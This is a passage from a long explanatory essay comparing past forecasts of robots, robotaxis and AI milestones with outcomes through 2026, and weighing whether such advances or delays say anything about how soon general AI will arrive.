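All of these predictions involve hands, homes, or both. Brooks did not predict in 2018 when robots would run or jump, so we can't tell from his record whether he would have been too pessimistic about legs. His newer predictions, for the ten years to 2036, cover humanoids. He thinks their hands will remain "pathetic compared to human hands", though "pathetic" will be hard to score. He also thinks walking humanoids will stay too dangerous to be near people unless engineers find new mechanical designs. He has built humanoids since 1992 and founded a company that put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, but he also runs a company that sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he isn't a neutral party.

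### What the researchers expected

The most systematic forecasts come from surveys of AI researchers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. It asked when AI would reach 32 milestones, and 352 people replied. Each person considered only a few milestones and gave three estimates for each, such as the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of success. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's estimates, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50 per cent as the forecast.

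One milestone was for a two-legged robot to "Beat the fastest human runners in a 5 kilometer race through city streets". The 28 people who answered gave a median of 11.8 years, or early 2028. Another was to fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing shop employee, for which 30 people gave a median of 5.6 years, or about the start of 2022. Survey respondents expected machines to be able to do the whole job of truck driving better and more cheaply than people by 2027.

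Nobody has staged exactly the race in the question. The closest event was the Beijing half-marathon of April 2026, which Honor's robot Lightning ran at an average of 2 minutes 23 seconds a kilometre. At that pace it would cover 5 kilometres in 11 minutes 57 seconds. Joshua Cheptegei took 12 minutes 35 seconds over the same distance in 2020, on a track with no corners or kerbs. Robots also beat the human record for 1,500 metres in August 2026, so they have outrun people over distances both shorter and longer than 5 kilometres.

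The objections to the half-marathon, such as the mapped route and the help from staff, apply here too, and the world's fastest runners were not in the race. But the survey asked when the feat would become feasible. The 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), defined this as the point when one of the best-funded laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. By that definition, the milestone was met in substance by April 2026 at the latest, about two years ahead of the 2016 forecast.

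The laundry forecast, by contrast, was at least four years too early. The milestone requires a robot to fold clothes as fast as a shop worker. Robots have folded clothes in many demonstrations, but in January 2026 Brooks described the grasping in humanoid makers' videos as painfully slow.

The truck forecast was for 2027, which has not arrived yet. Urmson's company Aurora began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck maker's request. Truckers also do much besides driving, so 2027 looks too early for automating the whole occupation.

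Researchers repeated the survey in 2022, and the new panel did worse on the race. Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the two rounds. It lists the 2016 median for the race as 2026, two years earlier than the figure in the paper, apparently because Alexander averaged the answers differently. The 2022 panel forecast 2032, six years later, so both panels in effect predicted a ten-year wait. The forecast for laundry moved five and a half years later, and the typical shift across all 32 milestones was three years.

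Alexander suspects that people asked for a date often say how hard the task sounds instead. If he is right, "about ten years" is a polite way to call something hard but possible, whatever the year, and the accuracy of the 2016 race forecast was partly luck. Horowitz (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, reports some evidence against him. In a survey from late 2019, researchers expected several near-term milestones sooner than they had before, which wouldn't happen if they always gave the same wait.

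In the 2023 round, 2,778 researchers answered, and they expected both the race and the laundry to be feasible within ten years. Answers in the same survey depended heavily on the wording of the question. Some researchers named the year by which they saw an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and they put it 17 years away. Others gave the chances for fixed dates, and their answers put it 34 years away. A two-year error on the running race is small compared with that 17-year difference.

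### Legs, wheels and hands

| Forecast | Date given | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2019: a million driverless Tesla taxis | End of 2020 | None by then | Too optimistic |
| Christiano, 2016: ten US cities, 60% likely | July 2023 | February to April 2026 | Too optimistic |
| Christiano, 2023: ten of the 50 largest cities | January 2026 | February to April 2026, if invited riders count | One to three months |
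| Brooks, 2018: taxis with free choice of stops in one big city | Not before 2032 | San Francisco, 2024, with remote help | Too pessimistic by eight years |
| Brooks, 2018: laboratory robot that can get around most homes | Not before 2026 | None by mid-2026 | Correct |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016: robot wins a 5 km city race | Early 2028 | April 2026, in substance | Too pessimistic by two years |
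| 2022 survey: the same race | 2032 | April 2026, in substance | Too pessimistic by six years |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016: folding laundry | Start of 2022 | Not by January 2026 | Too optimistic by four years or more |

The forecasts about cars were mostly too optimistic and the ones about running were too pessimistic, but this doesn't show that people overrated wheels and underrated legs, because the forecasts were about very different achievements. A robot can succeed in a race with one good run on a known course, while the car forecasts were about a public service that works every day in many cities. The equivalent for legs would be a robot that could jog across any town, daily, with nobody following it. If the 2016 survey had included a question about when a car would first drive a long way through traffic by itself, the correct answer would have been 2010 or earlier, since Google's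 cars had done so by then.

Whether a task needed hands is a better guide to which forecasts were too early. Those that did, such as laundry and Brooks's hopes for parcels and elderly care, were too early even when they predicted only a demonstration. The researchers surveyed in 2023 still expected AI to master manual work before mathematics. They thought it would take 17 years for AI to be able to wire a new house, 22 to prove publishable theorems and 27 to solve a famous open problem in mathematics. Moravec would have expected mathematics to come first.

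Whether forecasters had a reason to sound confident predicts their accuracy better than whether they were experts. Christiano remembers that the three people he asked who worked on self-driving cars thought even a 50 per cent chance by the date in question was crazy, and they were right. At about the same time, executives in their industry were publicly giving much earlier dates. His recollection of private conversations is weak evidence, but it fits with what the executives stood to gain.

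In his 2020 blog post *Driving across the uncanny valley*, the economist John Quiggin admitted that delays had proved his earlier predictions about self-driving cars wrong. He argued that removing the safety driver was the crucial step, and that after it "the rest is a matter of time". Eight months later Waymo offered the public rides without a safety driver, and it needed more than five years to expand from one area to ten. Quiggin was right about the direction, but he gave no date against which to check his forecast.

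The table has far fewer independent cases than rows. Nearly every forecast about cars depends on how fast one company, Waymo, expanded. The race forecasts depend on the opinions of a few dozen researchers and on a phone maker's decision to build a running robot. Alexander scored the whole 2016 list and found that the panel had been too early on six milestones and too late on six. One of the milestones it expected soonest was AI beating the best human players at Angry Birds. No AI had done this when Alexander wrote, possibly because few laboratories had any reason to try.

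## Did these advances show that general intelligence was near?

A correct forecast of when a robot will win a race leaves open whether the win is a sign that general intelligence is near. The argument that it is has four steps, though few people wrote them all down:

1. Experts thought that a certain problem, such as driving in traffic, was out of reach for machines.
2. Engineers solved it within a few years.
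3. Experts are therefore poor judges of what is out of reach, and other hard problems may fall just as quickly.
4. General intelligence is one of those problems, so it may arrive soon too.

General intelligence here covers mental work only, so a machine might have it without being able to fold a shirt.

The argument's early steps are weaker than they look. Levy and Murnane had called driving in traffic enormously difficult, rather than impossible, for the computers of 2004, and Google's cars of 2010 still needed someone on board who could take over. But even if both steps are right, the conclusion is too vague to dispute. Someone who puts the chance of general intelligence arriving soon at 1 per cent can agree that it "may" happen. The argument is interesting only if the advance should raise that chance noticeably.

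### How far should one advance move a forecast?

An advance is evidence that general AI is near only if it was more likely to happen in that case than if general AI is far off. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that general AI is near. Picture 1,000 possible worlds that fit everything this person knows. General AI is near in 100 of them and far off in 900. Engineers then achieve something impressive, which happens in 60 per cent of the near worlds and 40 per cent of the far ones. That leaves 60 near worlds and 360 far ones, so the chance that general AI is near becomes

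60 ÷ (60 + 360) ≈ 14 per cent

If general intelligence is near in 100 of 1,000 possible worlds and far off in the other 900, an advance that happens in half of each group leaves 50 near worlds and 450 far ones, so the chance that it is near is still 10 per cent. The chance is the same for an advance so surprising that it happens in only one in 20 worlds of each kind, which leaves 5 and 45. How surprising people find the advance therefore doesn't affect the result. To make "near" as likely as "far off", the advance would have to be nine times as likely in the near worlds as in the far ones.

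Anyone who would raise a forecast when an advance happens also has to lower it when the advance doesn't happen. With the 60 and 40 per cent above, a forecast of 10 per cent should fall to about 7 per cent if the advance doesn't happen.

Several advances count as separate evidence only if they are independent. Five independent advances, each 60 per cent likely if general intelligence was near and 40 per cent likely if it was far off, would raise a 10 per cent chance that it was near to about 46 per cent. But if one discovery led to all five, the other four were likely to follow the first in either case, and the chance should stay close to the 14 per cent that the first alone would give.

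### What produced each advance?

Nobody can look up these percentages for a real advance, but knowing how engineers achieved it helps us estimate them. When the engineers relied on something that general AI would also need, their success is more likely if general AI is near than if it is far off.

Google's cars of 2010 relied on lidar, prepared maps and traffic rules that programmers had written, none of which helps a machine translate a letter or prove a theorem. Engineers could have built those cars even if general AI was centuries away, so the cars were very weak evidence that it was near. They did depend on cheap computing, which general AI would presumably need as well, but the falling price of computing was already evident without them.

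The Atlas robots' backflips are even weaker evidence, because the movements were calculated using mathematical optimisation rather than learned. Optimisation has many uses, but people had used it for decades before Atlas, so the backflips revealed nothing new about what optimisation could do.

The 2012 jump in image recognition, by contrast, came from a method that also worked on other problems. The Toronto team trained a neural network on a large collection of photographs, using graphics chips designed for video games. The training procedure adjusts the network's numbers to reduce its errors on examples, which don't have to be pictures. Researchers got large gains from the same combination of layered networks, big collections of data and graphics chips in speech recognition, and later in language. In his January 2026 scorecard, Brooks describes language models as built on the networks of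 2012 with many more layers.

By 2016 a single method, deep learning, had succeeded in fields as different as speech, photographs and Go, which was a better reason to raise forecasts of AI progress than anything a car or a robot had done. This evidence is easy to overrate in hindsight, though. In 2012 nobody knew that deep learning would produce programs that could hold a conversation, and language also needed its own network design, the transformer, which researchers published in 2017.

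Self-driving cars and walking robots later adopted neural networks too. Those successes support the view that the method is general. But someone who had already raised a forecast of AI progress because of image recognition should not raise it again by the same amount for a robot's cartwheel, because the two advances share a cause.

Some people who worked on AI reasoned similarly. In *Can robotics take off like GenAI?* (2023), Nathan Lambert, a machine-learning researcher with a doctorate in reinforcement learning, attributed recent successes in machine control to specialising in one task or domain. His examples included drone racing, four-legged walking and the control of a fusion reactor. He expected "slow burns like autonomous vehicles" instead of robots that could suddenly do everything. Yet he also gave a careful version of the optimistic argument. If more data turned out to be enough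 to give robots the perception and movement that Moravec had found hard to program, he wrote, "there are very few things I wouldn't bet on AI solving". His bet would not cover robots that succeeded through hand-built equations.

### Performance and competence

Rodney Brooks warned against the optimistic argument in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, published in MIT Technology Review in October 2017. He argued that people see a performance and assume the competence a human would need to produce it. When a person says that a photo shows people playing Frisbee in a park, listeners assume that the person also knows what shape a Frisbee is, roughly how far someone can throw one, and whether a three-month-old can play. Image-labelling programs of the time could produce the same caption but could answer none of those questions. Brooks had already made this argument in 2015, in *Mistaking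 Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*. He later made it one of his three laws of AI, adding that the estimate of competence is usually "wildly overinflated".

The warning applies well to the robots. Brooks calls humanoids' somersaults "theater" because the robots have practised each stunt for the exact floors and walls they perform on.

Brooks's Frisbee example is now out of date. Language models answer all of those questions easily, and many can also label the photo. Brooks was right that the programs he described in 2017 lacked the competence to answer such questions, but he was too pessimistic about the method behind them. Researchers gave later programs that competence partly by training much larger neural networks on much more data.

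In the same essay he called the success of deep learning "an isolated event", 30 years in the making, and wrote that no law determines how often such events happen. He compared people who expected steady gains to his younger self, who had used the iPod to impress sponsors. An iPod costing about $400 held 10 gigabytes of music in 2002 and 160 in 2007. If that doubling had continued, it would have held 160,000 by 2017, but the largest-capacity iPhone that year held 256, because storage stopped growing once it could hold everything people wanted.

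The paper that introduced the transformer appeared four months before Brooks's essay. On 1 January 2018, Brooks predicted that the next big thing in AI would arrive between 2023 and 2027 and would come from work already under way. He was right about both, but he has acknowledged that he had no idea it would be language models.

The best reply to Brooks therefore draws partly on his record. Experts on AI have repeatedly failed to foresee what machines would do next, so their doubts about general AI deserve less weight. Brooks came close to conceding this in MIT Technology Review. He quoted the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's rule that when a distinguished but elderly scientist calls something impossible, "he is very probably wrong", and added that he should probably be wary of the rule himself.

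The reply is compatible with the warning, because a backflip can be evidence that sceptics misjudged robots without being evidence that Atlas understands anything. But the reply has a limit. Suppose someone would put the chance that general AI is near at 10 per cent on their own judgement, and then lowers it to 2 per cent out of respect for sceptical experts. If the experts' judgement turns out to be worthless, this person should go back to 10 per cent. Going higher would take some other reason, because discovering that the experts are unreliable is not itself evidence that general AI is near.

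Experts have also overestimated progress, as in their forecasts about laundry and driverless cars. Counting only the times machines beat expectations makes it seem that experts are always too cautious.

The reply is stronger for language models than for cars. Levy and Murnane doubted that computers could handle one particular task with the methods of their day. Brooks's doubts in 2017 were much broader. He wrote that research on general AI seemed stuck on problems of reasoning and common sense that were at least 50 years old. Progress on those problems bears directly on general intelligence, so the surprising progress of language models should have changed forecasts much more than a car driving itself on a mapped street should have.

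### Can a robot learn to use its hands?

Robot hands are a good test of how general the new methods are. Engineers have worked on them since about 1961 without getting close to human skill, and companies are now trying the approach that worked for language. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, states in *Introducing Index* that getting a robot to cope with new situations "is a Data Problem", and calls this the central finding of the last decade of AI research. If the company is right, the same approach will have worked in another field that seemed to need its own theory.

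In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Brooks argued that this approach would fail. He accepted that learning from huge amounts of data had transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language, and called the changes "head spinning for most researchers, including me". But he disagreed with Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who had concluded in 2019 that general methods running on ever more computing power beat methods with human knowledge built in.

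Brooks answered that engineers had prepared the data for speech, image and language systems. Speech systems usually receive sound already split into frequency bands, a technique that grew out of work on telephone networks. Image networks detect the same small patterns everywhere in a picture, a design that copies cells in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. Language models receive text cut into common pieces of words. Nobody has a comparable way of preparing touch data, because people have never built a technology for recording, storing and replaying touch.

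Brooks thought touch was essential to dexterity. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. In a Swedish experiment, a woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. With her fingertips numbed, she dropped and fumbled matches and took four times as long, although she could still see them and feel the forces in her muscles. Companies such as Figure and Tesla were training robots largely on videos of people, which contain no touch data. Brooks also suspected that robots were learning the wrong thing, because most learned to turn each sensor reading directly into an action, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He expected the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

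In response to videos of robots folding laundry, he cited his colleague Benjie Holson, who had pointed out that a robot can fold a towel by pinching it, can see whether its grip is good, and needs a precision of only one to three centimetres. Holson had proposed harder tests, such as hanging up a man's shirt with one sleeve inside out or cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand.

### The robots of 2026

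A year after Brooks's essay, Figure produced the strongest result against it. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes the test of Helix 2.5, the network that controls the company's humanoid. Figure had the robot tidy a living room, fold towels and make a bed in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes where the company had collected no data. The toys, towels and bedding were also new to the robot. Figure fixed the scoring rules beforehand, gave no credit for partly finished jobs, and counted an attempt as a failure if a person had to step in for safety.

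The robot completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56 per cent, according to Леви's *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*. Figure trained a second version of the network on the same examples of the three chores, but without first training it on Index, the company's collection of videos of people doing everyday things. That version succeeded about 9 per cent of the time. Since the company kept everything else the same, the videos account for the difference. More than 86,000 people contribute to Index each week, and it grows by about 35 minutes of video every second.

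So videos of people can teach a robot a lot about working in an unfamiliar house, even without touch data. The test is weaker evidence about dexterity, because a towel counted as folded if its four corners came within an inch of each other, and Holson had said a robot could manage that precision by sight. The robot also had up to three minutes for each towel. Figure itself cautions that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

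A smaller company, LiberAI (2026), used the language model GPT-6 to generate 60 tasks and had its robot try each one ten times, without having trained it on robot demonstrations of those tasks. The robot succeeded in 63.5 per cent of attempts at picking things up and putting them down, 34 per cent at other handling tasks, and 10.5 per cent at the hardest group, which included long tasks with many steps.

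LiberAI also compared sources of training data, and the result supports part of Brooks's case. A network trained on 10,000 hours of sensor-glove recordings did better than one trained on 2 million hours of web video, and training on both worked best. The glove records the positions and paths of the hand, so the lack of accurate movement measurements in web video may have mattered more than the lack of touch.

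Rivière and Denain's *Where Autonomy Works* (2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, is the broadest survey of such results. It judged robots by their reliability, speed and ability to cope with new places and objects, and found that few demonstrations tested that last ability. The table shows some of the rates it collected alongside the later results.

| Robot maker and task | Conditions | Success rate |
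|---|---|---|
| DYNA Robotics: folding napkins | More than 850 in one 24-hour run | 99.4% |
| Physical Intelligence: folding T-shirts and shorts | Company's own tests | 95% |
| Physical Intelligence: folding jeans and similar items | Company's own tests | 75% |
| Figure: three household chores | 30 unfamiliar homes | 56% |
| Physical Intelligence: tasks inspired by Holson's list | Usually under nine hours of training data per task | About 52% |
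| LiberAI: 60 varied tasks | No robot demonstrations of the tasks | 36% |

The companies ran different tests, so their results can't be compared precisely. Still, the robots did best when they repeated one simple job and worst when the job was varied or new. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports a similar figure for a robot in a working laundry, which ran without help 92 per cent of the time.

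Physical Intelligence's attempt at Holson's tasks is the most direct challenge to Brooks, because Holson had chosen them to be hard. One robot unlocked a door with a key, which Holson called "a crazy hard precision skill especially without any force sensing". But the robot was about five times slower than a person. It also turned the key to the right angle without looking at the keyhole, which Rivière and Denain took as a sign that the company had trained it on those particular locks.

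The best evidence against Brooks's ten-year forecast is the Chinese battery maker CATL's use of humanoids to plug connectors into battery packs. CATL claims the robots are 99 per cent reliable at human speed, though the connectors hang on flexible cables that twist and sag, which robots usually handle badly. However, a factory can arrange everything around one such job, and Brooks's forecast was about whether the robots would earn back their cost, which CATL's claim doesn't settle.

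Rivière and Denain also found that every leading company working on the hardest tasks now starts with a large network trained on broad data and adjusts it to the job. Language researchers made the same switch in the previous decade. The Toyota Research Institute compared this approach with networks trained for a single task, using 1,800 real attempts and 47,000 simulated ones. The broadly trained network did as well or better in nearly every case. This supports the claim that the method carries over from language to robot hands, although the robots are still much less skilled than people.

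### Language models with robot bodies

If language models already have much of the general ability that people once hoped to see in robots, they might be able to control a robot without special training. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic, tested this on several simulated robots. When language models chose each movement of a robot arm, they completed between 0 and 5.5 per cent of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. None of them got a collapsed humanoid to stand up. The models did far better when they supervised a network already trained to control the arm, but the pair usually did worse than that network on its own. The strongest models helped only with tasks the network could not do alone.

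Newer models show the same unevenness. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong reports a test from November 2026 in which nine language models directed a simulated humanoid while separate software kept it balanced. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts. All nine got full marks for finding their way around a warehouse, but none put any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes in total. When they succeeded in moving a box to a shelf, they pressed it between the robot's palms without using its fingers.

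Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* found a similar split in a test of 42 simulated tasks. GPT-6 Astra did very well on tasks that needed knowledge or reasoning, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number, and badly on tasks that needed precision, such as putting tubes into a rack. The best specialised robot networks had the opposite strengths. Skill with objects and skill at reasoning can evidently develop separately, so robots' running and jumping in the 2010s was a poor guide to how soon machines would reason well.

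Part of the remaining gap lies in how engineers connect a model to its robot. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment in which researchers had Astra use real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in five of ten attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes. With new controls that let it change the arms' speed and send several commands at once, the same model succeeded in all ten attempts, with a median of four minutes. If the new controls had no effect, a difference this large in success rates would occur by chance only about 3 per cent of the time.

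## Does the slow arrival of driverless cars show that general intelligence is far off?

Some writers took the first self-driving cars as a sign that general intelligence was near, while others took the long wait for driverless taxis as a sign that it was far off. Rodney Brooks made the simplest version of the pessimistic argument in his May 2019 blog post *AGI Has Been Delayed*. He argued that a machine with human-level general intelligence could do whatever people can do, including drive, so no such machine can exist before a machine can drive. Brooks thought driving needed far less than general intelligence, so he considered it a very low minimum requirement.

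Brooks based his date on Chris Urmson's 2019 forecast that driverless cars would phase in over 30 to 50 years. He took Urmson's caution seriously because Urmson ran a self-driving company and had reason to be optimistic. Counting from 2019 gives 2049 to 2069, and on Brooks's reasoning general intelligence could come no sooner.

If that is right, it rules out Ray Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 and the view of the 37 per cent of respondents at a 2018 conference who expected it within five to ten years. Brooks went further and called the experts in a recent book by Martin Ford wildly optimistic on average. But their 18 forecasts averaged 2099, and a minimum of 2069, the end of Urmson's range, can't count against that. Brooks's belief that driving is a small part of intelligence does count against it, but he did not estimate how long the rest would take.

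### Everything a person can do

The logic is sound if general intelligence means being able to do everything a person can do. It could then arrive no earlier than machines can match every human skill, and folding laundry might take them longer than driving. But the argument doesn't limit how soon a machine could outdo people at research while being unable to drive. Such a machine could design medicines, write software and improve AI itself, so most of the hopes and fears people attach to AGI would apply to it.

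Driving is barely physical, so leaving physical skills out of the definition of AGI doesn't settle whether driving counts. The computer sends electrical commands to the steering and brakes, and the hard part is seeing what is on the road and predicting what it will do. Someone who defines AGI by mental work has to decide whether that work includes quick, continuous seeing. Brooks's minimum applies if it does, but not if AGI means doing any job that a person could do at a desk.

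The argument also assumes something close to its own conclusion. Suppose a laboratory built a full general intelligence in 2035. It could learn to drive, so self-driving cars would be possible by about 2035. Anyone who is sure that machines won't drive before 2049 has therefore ruled out general intelligence before 2049. Urmson knew more about self-driving cars than almost anyone, but that didn't tell him whether some other part of AI was about to advance suddenly.

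### Thirty to fifty years until what?

A reader of Brooks's post pointed out that Urmson, in another interview, expected "small-scale deployments in the next five years", followed by a phase-in over 30 to 50 years. Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?*, which reposts part of an interview with Slate, contains a similar forecast that Americans would see the cars in a handful of cities within five to ten years and everywhere in 30 to 50.

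Brooks told the reader he was "mining words" and insisted Urmson meant that Level 5, the engineering standard for a car that can drive itself on any road at any time, was decades away. Brooks expected the early services to fall short of that standard, and he was right, as they still run only inside mapped areas. He was also right to dismiss another quotation, in which Urmson said his company's partners wanted tens of thousands of vehicles around 2020 or 2021.

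But none of the quoted remarks mentions Level 5, and "everywhere" could mean either that the cars can go anywhere or that most cars on the road are driverless. The two can be decades apart, because people would keep driving their existing cars for many years after a driverless one was perfected. Forecasts of AGI usually concern the first such machine. Brooks compared its arrival with the end of the spread of driverless cars, which makes the minimum look later than it is.

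Brooks (2026) has since drawn the distinction himself in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. He complains that people make badly wrong predictions because they jump between the pace of research, the pace of hype and the pace of mass adoption. He thinks even software usually takes 20 years or more to spread, and hardware takes longer. His example of slow hardware is the driverless car. He heard Ernst Dickmanns describe the autobahn drive in 1987 and rode in one of Google's cars on a California highway in 2012. By this later account, a forecast of when driverless cars will be everywhere is about adoption, and can't be used to predict when a laboratory will first build something.

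A weaker form of the 2019 argument still holds. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A leading roboticist punctures the hype about self-driving cars* (2026), Brooks objects that promoters have quietly redefined "self-driving", which used to mean a car with no driver on board and nobody sending it control inputs remotely. No car yet meets that standard everywhere a person could drive, so no machine yet has the full range of human abilities. This is true, but it describes only the present and is no guide to when that might change.

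### Ten conditions multiplied together

Ari Allyn-Feuer, who directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, a research engineer at OpenAI, made a much more detailed case for a long wait. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) put the chance of AGI by 2043 at 0.4 per cent. They wrote the paper for a contest run by the foundation Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance at between 10 and 45 per cent.

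Their definition of "transformative" AGI was demanding. It had to do nearly all valuable work, including manual work, for no more than a person costs, which they took as $25 an hour. It also had to be in use on a large scale. They then listed ten things that all had to happen for it to arrive, and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| What has to happen by 2043 | Chance |
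|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AI to learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Industry vastly expands the supply of chips and power | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Delay caused by AI itself doesn't | 90% |
| War doesn't | 70% |
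| A pandemic doesn't | 90% |
| A severe depression doesn't | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admitted that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a small answer. Ten conditions that are each 90 per cent likely have only a 35 per cent chance of all coming true. The method is fair if every condition is necessary and each estimate takes full account of the earlier successes, but some readers doubted both. For instance, people would have an enormous incentive to build the chips once the algorithms had been invented and made cheap.

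The paper uses self-driving cars as evidence that algorithms and learning methods were not yet good enough. It calls driving "child's play" compared with AGI, since baby animals avoid collisions and people have taught rats and even goldfish to drive in a rudimentary way. It lists 31 forecasts of self-driving cars. The earliest, in a 1940 book, expected them by 1960, and Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, expected them by 1985. By the paper's count, 27 of the forecasts had failed and four had not yet come due. Seven of the 27 were Elon Musk's, so the list is less varied than its length suggests.

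Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also cited investors' low expectations, noting that Uber and Lyft had left the field, self-driving start-ups had lost 81 per cent of their value in two years, and even Waymo was worth only $30 billion. They doubted that AI drivers would match people in cost and quality by 2043. That now looks too pessimistic about quality, at least on city streets, where Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. They also counted walking as unsolved, because Boston Dynamics didn't use neural networks and robots that did kept tripping on flat floors. Less than two years later, Boston Dynamics' electric Atlas was running and turning cartwheels with trained networks.

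Their best argument explains why driving took so long when chess and Go did not. DeepMind's program AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself in nine hours. Each game took very little computation, and a simple function could determine who had won. A car company has to put fleets on real roads, where mistakes such as collisions do too much harm for the system to learn from large numbers of them. Simulators help, but they copy traffic imperfectly. This explanation predicts that AI will be slow wherever practice is expensive or dangerous and good work is hard to tell from bad, but it gives no reason to expect delays elsewhere.

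Paul Christiano, who had lost his bets on driverless taxis that summer, challenged Sanders on the paper in a public exchange. He thought it counted the same delay several times. Poor algorithms, a shortage of computing power and slow learning would each explain why the cars were late, so the delay couldn't be strong evidence for all three.

Christiano also used self-driving cars to challenge the paper's estimate of the computing required. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had guessed that the human brain does the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ calculations a second. If driving takes even 1 per cent of that, a car needs at least 10¹⁸. Christiano put the computers in self-driving cars at about 10¹⁴, a ten-thousandth of that, so on the paper's assumptions it should have been astonishing that they could drive at all. Sanders called this an excellent argument, but answered that driving on mapped streets might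 need far less computing than being able to drive on any road.

Sanders also said in advance what would change his mind. If driverless taxis still struggled with crowded car parks and rare situations in 2030, he would lower his forecast for AGI. If they had spread across the United States but remained rare elsewhere, he would leave it unchanged. If they could quickly learn to drive in new countries with new rules, he would take that as strong evidence that AGI was closer. So far, Waymo's growth to 15 American areas fits the second case, but its trouble with roadworks is the kind of problem that would push him towards a lower forecast.

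### Why can't I hail a robotaxi?

A shorter version of the argument appeared in December 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people worry about advanced AI. *If AGI is imminent, why can't I hail a robotaxi?* asks how likely it is that nobody would have achieved Level 5 driving by 2023 if AGI were going to arrive by 2030 or 2035. Driving seems narrower than general intelligence, so one would expect it to come early on the way to AGI.

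This avoids Brooks's trouble with Urmson, because it relies only on the fact that Level 5 had not arrived. But that fact may not change a forecast much. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of Level 5 not having arrived was 70 per cent if AGI is near and 95 per cent if it is far off. Someone who began with a 10 per cent chance that AGI was near should then drop to about 8 per cent. To cut the forecast in half, the absence of Level 5 would have to be less than half as likely if AGI is near as if it is far off.

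One commenter gave a reason to think that AGI by 2035 would not be so surprising. In December 2011, twelve years before the essay, neural networks were a neglected area of AI, and the network that transformed image recognition did not exist. A new branch of AI had grown from almost nothing in those twelve years, and the essay's date of 2035 was another twelve years away. He said this was a case against confident scepticism, not a case for expecting AGI by then. Another commenter thought that anyone who had used a chatbot already knew how unreliable AI was, without needing the example of driverless cars.

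A self-driving car also has less room than a chatbot to improve by using a bigger model, because it has to carry its computer and run it from the battery. A language model in a data centre doesn't have this limit. A reader of Christiano's post on his bets estimated the effect for Tesla. The chip drew about 36 watts, so it would use 0.36 kilowatt-hours over ten hours of driving, less than 1 per cent of a 55 kilowatt-hour battery. A chip ten times as powerful would use more than 6 per cent, and one a hundred times as powerful would use most of the battery.

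### Is driving a typical job?

The robotaxi essay and the <1 per cent estimate both rest on the assumption that driving is an easy problem, which machines should solve well before the hard ones. Christiano doubted this because people evolved to be good at seeing the world and reacting to it quickly, so driving might be at least as hard for a machine as engineering or science. He added that this was not an after-the-fact excuse, since the idea that perception is the easy part had gone out of fashion long before 2016.

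Christiano also thought driving was an unusual job because most of it is easy, and the skill lies in avoiding mistakes in rare dangerous moments. A programmer can test and revise code, and a bad draft usually hurts nobody. In much skilled work, the exceptional moments are chances to do something good, so a machine that succeeds only occasionally can already be useful. He concluded that it was a mistake to expect reliability to hold back software as much as it had held back cars.

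He accepted part of the pessimists' lesson. The gap between "pretty good" and "good enough" was much bigger than he had guessed from outside, and he expected similar gaps throughout machine learning. This made his forecasts somewhat more cautious, but in 2023 he still gave about a 30 per cent chance that by July 2033 AI would matter as much to the economy as cheap simulations of any human expert would.

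Karpathy, Tesla's former head of self-driving, draws a somewhat more pessimistic lesson from the same history. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, his interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he disputed that self-driving had taken a decade, because he thought it still wasn't finished. By self-driving he meant a world in which people no longer need a driving licence. He called the remaining problems of AI tractable but difficult, and expected AGI to arrive gradually, without a visible jump in economic growth. Although he coined the term "march of nines", he put AGI only about ten years away. He made that estimate in 2025, before the advances of the following year.

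Christiano noticed a sharp difference between the two cases. The people he had met who worked on self-driving cars thought his forecast for taxis far too optimistic, while the AI researchers he most respected thought his 30 per cent for 2033 too low. Insiders can be too excited about their own field, and he had chosen whom to respect, but a later check of forecasts favours the insiders. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. The people with the best record of forecasting world events underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders overestimated it only slightly.

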